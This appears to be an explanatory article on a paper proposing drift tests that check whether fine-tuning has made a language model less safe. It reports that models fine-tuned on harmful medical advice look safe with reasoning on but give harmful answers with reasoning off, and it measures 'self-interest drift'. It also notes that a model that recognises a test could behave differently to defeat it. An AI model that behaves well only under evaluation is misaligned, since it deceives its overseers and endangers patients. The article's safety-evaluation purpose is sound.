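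| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful medical advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

Turning reasoning on or off doesn't change the model's weights. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looked almost as good as the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave harmful answers to 42% of medical questions that were not in its training data. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If the supplier tested with reasoning on and the clinic switched it off, the clinic could be running a much more dangerous model than the supplier's results suggested. Kaplan recommends testing with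 reasoning both on and off.

For refusals, the test is still too coarse. It used only 35 harmful requests, and the smallest drift it could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 points across the comparisons he lists. Fine-tuning on entirely correct medical advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 87.1% to 78.6%, the kind of drop that would worry the clinic's supplier, but the test couldn't distinguish it from chance. By the square-root rule, detecting a five-point drift would take about 300 requests in one of these comparisons and about 760 in the least precise one.

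Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge does little harm here because its biases cancel when it rates both versions, but this holds only if the biases are the same for both. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made Qwen models answer with single letters, which the judge often labelled unsafe, so the bias appeared only after the change. Kaplan's classifier agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 replies to harmful requests, but it had trouble with replies based on a misunderstanding of the question, which damaged models may give more often.

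The proposal comes from the first version of a single-author paper. The author tested two small models and caused most of the drift himself with harmful data. He acknowledges that a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could defeat any test of this kind. He also didn't set his reference limits for "no effect" before taking the measurements, so his study wouldn't meet the draft ISO requirement on thresholds. A supplier that used the method in a change control plan could set those limits in the plan.

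A drift test measures the change in a failure rate, so a customer also needs to know the original rate. Suppose a provider has shown a failure rate below 1%, and a drift test on the same kinds of request rules out a rise of more than five percentage points. The customer can then claim only that the new rate is below about 6%. The measured change also depends on which model is used as the reference. Kaplan mostly compares against a model fine-tuned on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful data. A deployer who wants to know how much of the provider's claim still holds should compare against the provider's original model.

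Anyone who can query both versions can run the test, including a deployer without access to the weights. But once the provider withdraws the old version, the deployer can only compare new replies with stored ones. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified Qwen model varied by up to about three points between servers, so a deployer using stored replies would have to allow for at least that much error.
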